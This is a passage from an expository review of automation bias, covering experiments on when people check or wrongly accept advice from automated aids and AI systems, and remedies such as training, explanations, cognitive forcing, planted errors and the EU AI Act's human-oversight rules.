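| Every request | 500 | 0.5 | 99.1% |
| Only requests to delete files or send data | 50 | 1.4 | 99.3% |
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the user who reads nothing approves ten times as many harmful actions as the user who reads everything. The user in the second row reads a tenth of the requests and catches 80% as many harmful ones as the user who reads everything. Reading a tenth may be the best of the three policies if reading takes a long time and the harm is moderate.

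Changes in the approval rate over time are also hard to interpret. A rise could mean that the user has stopped reading, that the agent has improved, or that the user has learned to give clearer instructions. The rate can also fall while the user's behaviour stays the same. If the user who reads everything gives the agent standing permission for 400 of the harmless actions, 100 requests remain, and the approval rate drops from 99.1% to 95.5%. Users who turn off the requests altogether check the least, but they no longer appear in the figures.

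A harmful result can also come from several steps that each look harmless. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder, and an hour later ask to publish the folder. Each request is reasonable by itself, and a user who reads the second carefully may not remember the first. This error could occur even if the user's effort never dropped, so counting it as automation bias would misidentify the cause.

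In a test environment where approvals do no damage, researchers could measure checking more directly by inserting requests that users should refuse and recording whether users open the details before clicking. If users refused fewer of these requests late in a long session, the cause could be fatigue or growing trust in the agent. Giving some users a rest could help to distinguish the two, because a rest should restore tired users' attention but would give trusting users no new reason to distrust the agent.

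## What makes people check advice

If people accept advice to save effort, they should check more of it when checking takes less work, when an error would have worse consequences for them, or when the software makes them stop before they can accept. Telling them that the aid can be wrong should change little, because checking takes as much work as before. But if they accept advice because they overrate the aid, warning them or letting them see it fail should help more than making checks quicker. Trials of remedies can therefore help test these explanations of automation bias, although few researchers designed them to do so.

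### Warnings

In her experiment with one-person and two-person crews, Skitka also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another learned that they had to. The third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

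| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must check, and learned about automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Participants who learned about the bias made about a third fewer commission errors than the first group. The order to check made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the "Verify" prompt. None of the training affected omission errors.

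Effort could explain why the training reduced only commission errors. A student can avoid following a wrong instruction by glancing at one gauge at a known moment, but to catch an event that the aid has missed, the student has to keep watching every gauge and the map while steering, because nothing signals when to look. Effort is a weaker explanation for why the prompt failed, since the prompt appeared exactly when a glance would have helped. But it appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so students may soon have learned to ignore it.

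A warning can also make people check more carefully without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Some participants read beforehand that similar systems had made errors, and were told to check all the relevant information.

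In the first task, the warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 for those who received only basic instructions. But they did not choose significantly better. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants, compared with 4.10 in the basic group. In the second task, the warned group averaged 4.39 and the basic group 4.46.

The basic group already did so well that the warning could not have helped much. Warned participants also did some of their extra checking in the wrong place. In the second task, they spent about twice as long on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but they could find the dashboard's errors only on the pages about the applicants' backgrounds. A warning that named the likely errors, such as unrecognised foreign degrees, might have worked better than a general one.

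Warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly than unwarned participants did (4.26 compared with 3.72 on a five-point scale). The difference could be false confidence, but it may partly reflect the additional reading, because two of the four questions asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked.

### Experiencing a failure

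People respond more strongly to seeing an aid fail than to being told it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and handled all ten correctly for the rest.

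The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| Error | Only warned about failures | Also experienced missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

The percentages come from only about ten people per group, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the first one. By the second missed alarm, the group that had only been warned did almost as well as the other, apparently because experiencing one real failure had affected them more than the warning.

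About 74% of all the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups, so the benefit did not extend to diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, the pattern was reversed. Students who had received wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

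This is roughly how a sensible person would learn. With the uniform prior used earlier, a student who has seen the aid catch all ten faults should estimate that it misses 1 in 12, or 8%. One who has seen it miss two of the ten should estimate 3 in 12, or 25%. But the eight diagnoses the second student saw were all correct, so that student has no more reason than the first to doubt the next one. To make people check everything an aid does, trainers would need to show them each way it can fail.

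In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that bad experiences had stronger effects than good ones. This can be reasonable, because after ten correct cases, an eleventh lowers the estimated error rate only from 8.3% to 7.7%, while a failure raises it to 15.4%.

These results suggest that effort alone doesn't determine whether people check, since checking took the same work in both groups. People seem to weigh that work against how likely they think an error is. Training can therefore also teach them to check too much. If an aid fails in 20% of training cases but only 1% of real ones, users may waste time on checks or stop using the aid.

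*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote after these experiments, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The conclusion fits the experiments if "prevent" means eliminate. Skitka's best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and most of Bahner's students accepted the wrong diagnosis. But training can still help considerably, as the fall in missed faults from 80% to 18% shows.

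Some people check advice and still accept it when it is wrong. Of Bahner's students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 20% had looked up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They needed help interpreting the readings, or a reason to take them seriously. Alberdi et al. (2009) also criticise the assumption that complacency is the main risk and that training is the natural defence. Training would do little to help a mammogram reader who misses a cancer because the software has marked too many harmless areas.

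### Answering for the result

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 181 students used an imperfect aid in a flight simulator, and some of them were held accountable for their performance. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-related errors, but those held accountable for their speed did not.

This supports the cost-benefit version of the effort-based explanation. The aid was no more reliable and the gauges were no easier to read, but students found more errors once accuracy mattered to them, so they must have been able to notice at least some of the errors they would otherwise have missed. Judging by the speed condition, a pharmacy that holds its staff accountable for speed by counting prescriptions per hour should not expect them to check more as a result.

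Other attempts to make people feel responsible have failed. Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The study had only 25 pilots, and they may already have felt responsible for the aircraft.

Kupfer and colleagues told another group of participants that EU data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the choice and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These participants reported feeling more responsible but did not check more than the basic group. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability may work only when people answer for how they decide rather than for the outcome. That does not fit the instructions well, since they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the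 instructions may have added little because people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them.

Accountability can also increase acceptance if people are held accountable only for mistakes they make by overriding the aid. Suppose a hospital investigates whenever a pharmacist overrides the aid and a patient is harmed, but blames the software when the pharmacist followed it. A cautious pharmacist will then follow the aid, even against good evidence. To encourage checking, the hospital would have to treat avoidable errors the same way whether the pharmacist followed the aid or overrode it.

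### Making a check cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested the effort-based account most directly. Vasconcelos and her colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort and benefits of working on the task against those of relying on the AI, so an explanation from the AI helps only if it makes finding an error much easier. They were challenging some researchers' conclusion that overreliance is an unavoidable part of how people think. That conclusion came from earlier experiments, which had often found that people followed wrong AI advice just as readily when the AI explained it.

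"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In some conditions, the AI explained its answer by highlighting a path. People could check whether the path ran into a wall, which took far less work than solving a difficult maze. When the mazes were hard, people who saw these explanations followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. The explanations made little difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit without help. Explanations that were harder to use helped less. People also followed fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

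In the last experiment, the researchers measured how much people valued different explanations, adapting a method that Westbrook and colleagues had used to put a price on mental effort. The results again fitted the cost-benefit model.

The results match the model's predictions about both effort and reward, which is unusual in this field. But a maze is close to an ideal case, because the highlighted path is a complete proof that anyone can check by eye. An explanation of why an applicant would make a good manager cannot be a complete proof, because the evidence that would settle the question does not exist yet.

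An explanation can make advice quicker or slower to check. In the earlier example, the pharmacist's 2-minute check was worthwhile when an error meant losing more than about 74 minutes. If the screen shows the patient's kidney result next to the safe range for the drug, the check might take 20 seconds and be worthwhile for any error that means losing more than about 12 minutes. If the aid instead adds a technical paragraph that takes 90 seconds to read, and the pharmacist still has to open the patient's record, a full check takes 3.5 minutes and is worthwhile only when an error means losing more than about 130 minutes.

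The pharmacist has good reason to skip the aid's paragraph of explanation, but may still take its presence as a sign that the aid is reliable. The explanation would then make errors seem less likely and take more work to find, so the pharmacist would be more likely to accept the advice unchecked.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and similarly concluded that technical or demanding explanations can reinforce misplaced trust. Overly simple ones can too, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Explanations can make users more willing to accept a system, but often don't make their decisions more accurate. A simple explanation can fail because it is easy to read but doesn't help the user check the advice. For example, "The applicant has strong leadership skills" gives a recruiter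 nothing to compare with the application.

The review also finds that putting more effort into verification makes people less complacent about an AI's wrong recommendations. This is consistent with people accepting advice that is hard to check, because the finding concerns the effort people make, not the effort a check requires. People who work harder at checking catch more errors, and they are more likely to do that work when each check is easier.

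Another way to save effort is to show people which recommendations to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. An aid helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and judged the aid's accuracy better.

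Suppose the aid marks 40 of the pharmacist's 200 prescriptions as uncertain, and 4 of its 6 errors are among them. Checking those 40 takes 80 minutes and catches 3.6 errors on average, whereas checking 40 at random would catch only 1.1. The marks help only if the aid is less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise, checking the marked prescriptions is no better than checking at random, and the pharmacist may be less careful with the other 160.

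### Deciding before the advice appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. They borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where it means interrupting a quick judgment to prompt a more careful one. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to lower its carbohydrate content, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

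The researchers tested three designs. In one, participants chose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they asked for it. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they still sometimes followed it. They tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

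The first design is the most interesting for the effort-based explanation, which predicts that people who already have an answer will accept less advice. But people may also stick to their first answer because it is theirs. In that case, they would reject good advice along with bad.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, and found the AI less useful. The extra step did not slow them down overall, perhaps because radiologists have to form a view of the image anyway.

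A more obvious drawback of compulsory waiting is the time it takes. A 30-second pause before each of 200 recommendations would add up to 100 minutes, enough for the pharmacist to make 50 full checks. The pause is worthwhile only if people use it to think, and not everyone does. Buçinca and colleagues found that their designs helped people with a high need for cognition more than people with a low one. If people accept advice unchecked because they dislike mental effort, those who most need the remedy may benefit least from it.

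### Aids that ask questions

A more radical remedy is to remove the recommendation. In what the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, users propose an answer and the system provides evidence for and against it. A doctor might enter "pneumonia" and see which of the patient's results support that diagnosis and which do not. The system recommends no answer for users to accept, so premise 3 no longer applies in its original form.

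A doctor using an aid that evaluates their own ideas could still enter the first diagnosis that comes to mind, look at the supporting evidence and stop there. Romeo and Conti describe how confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports an existing belief, can make people rely too much on systems that agree with them. An aid of this kind could make the problem worse unless it also draws attention to alternatives.

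*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested a milder version in which an AI turned its explanation into a question. The 204 participants judged whether arguments on divisive subjects were logically valid. For example, if an argument claimed that immigrants cause crime because one immigrant committed a robbery, the AI might ask whether one case is enough to support a claim about a whole group. People who received questions recognised flawed arguments better than those who received direct explanations or no help.

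The system in this experiment was always correct, so the result shows that questions can help people reason, but not that they help people resist wrong advice. A misleading question could direct attention to the wrong part of an argument, just as a misleading answer could. Questions may also lose their effect with repetition. If an aid asks the pharmacist 200 times a day whether the dose suits the patient's kidneys, clicking "yes" is likely to become a habit.

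### Breaks, quotas and planted errors

An organisation can also change the work around the aid, for example by adding breaks. If fatigue makes people accept advice unchecked, more breaks should lead to more checking. The evidence on breaks comes mainly from the studies of telephone nurses and is mixed. None of the experiments on AI advice discussed so far gave some users more rest than others, so they do not show whether breaks increase checking.

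Those experiments did not vary quotas either, but a high quota can leave too little time to check every recommendation. Suppose the pharmacist needs 1 minute to handle a prescription and 2 minutes to check the aid's advice. In an 8-hour day, the pharmacist can handle and check 160 prescriptions. With a quota of 200, handling takes 200 minutes and leaves 280, enough for 140 checks. At least 60 recommendations will go unchecked, however alert, well trained or responsible the pharmacist is. Management would have to lower the quota, make checks quicker or decide which cases can go unchecked.

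People become worse at finding errors as errors become rare, and planted errors address this problem too. Airport security already uses a version of this remedy. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn at once whether they spotted them. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that, in laboratory searches, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep finding targets once those targets became rare again.

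Figures from Wolfe's earlier experiment allow a rough estimate of whether planting errors in a decision aid's advice is worth the time. Suppose the aid is wrong on 2 of 200 prescriptions and the pharmacist checks them all. People missed 30% of errors at that frequency, so an average of 0.6 errors would get through. Adding 20 planted errors would make about 10% of the recommendations wrong. People missed 16% at that rate, so an average of only 0.32 real errors would get through. Checking the planted cases would take 40 minutes and prevent 0.28 errors, or about 143 minutes per error prevented. That would be worthwhile for mistakes that send patients to hospital, but not for those that someone can easily correct at the counter.

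The benefit would be smaller if rarity affects dose checks less than it affects picture searches. The pharmacy would also have to keep planted prescriptions from reaching patients. Users who do not know which errors were planted will think the aid is worse than it is and may start to reject good advice. Telling them about each planted error immediately afterwards, as airports do, would reduce that problem.

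Among the trials with decision aids, the training by Bahner and colleagues comes closest to planting errors during real work, but its deliberate failures came before the main task. An organisation could also use planted errors to measure how often its staff catch wrong advice, even if the errors did not improve checking.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias in high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

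These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

The EU's data-protection law gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Kupfer and colleagues cite a legal analysis under which passively approving a system's output is not enough and a person must actively assess it. But participants in their study who learned of this law did not check more.

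The trials suggest that knowing about the bias helps but is not enough. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about it, but missed as many unannounced events as before. The warned recruiters in the dashboard experiment read more but did not choose significantly better, and most of Bahner's students who had only been warned overlooked the first missed alarm. A supplier that responded to Article 14 by adding a warning to the manual could make its users aware of the bias without solving most of the problem.

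Kahn and colleagues divide the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. Awareness concerns only the user. Romeo and Conti cite a legal study by Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), who argue that neither the data-protection law nor the AI Act deals adequately with the bias. However, the Act's other requirements could be read more strictly. If overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly and override it, a regulator could ask how long a check takes, whether the screen shows the necessary evidence and whether disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which could include enough time to check.

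Article 14 requires more than awareness for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, but her crews watched the same screen together and did not give separate verdicts, which could be an important difference. If two people each catch 90% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. If each relies on the other and checks only a random half of the cases, each catches 45% and about 30% get past both, compared with the 10% that one person checking every case would miss.
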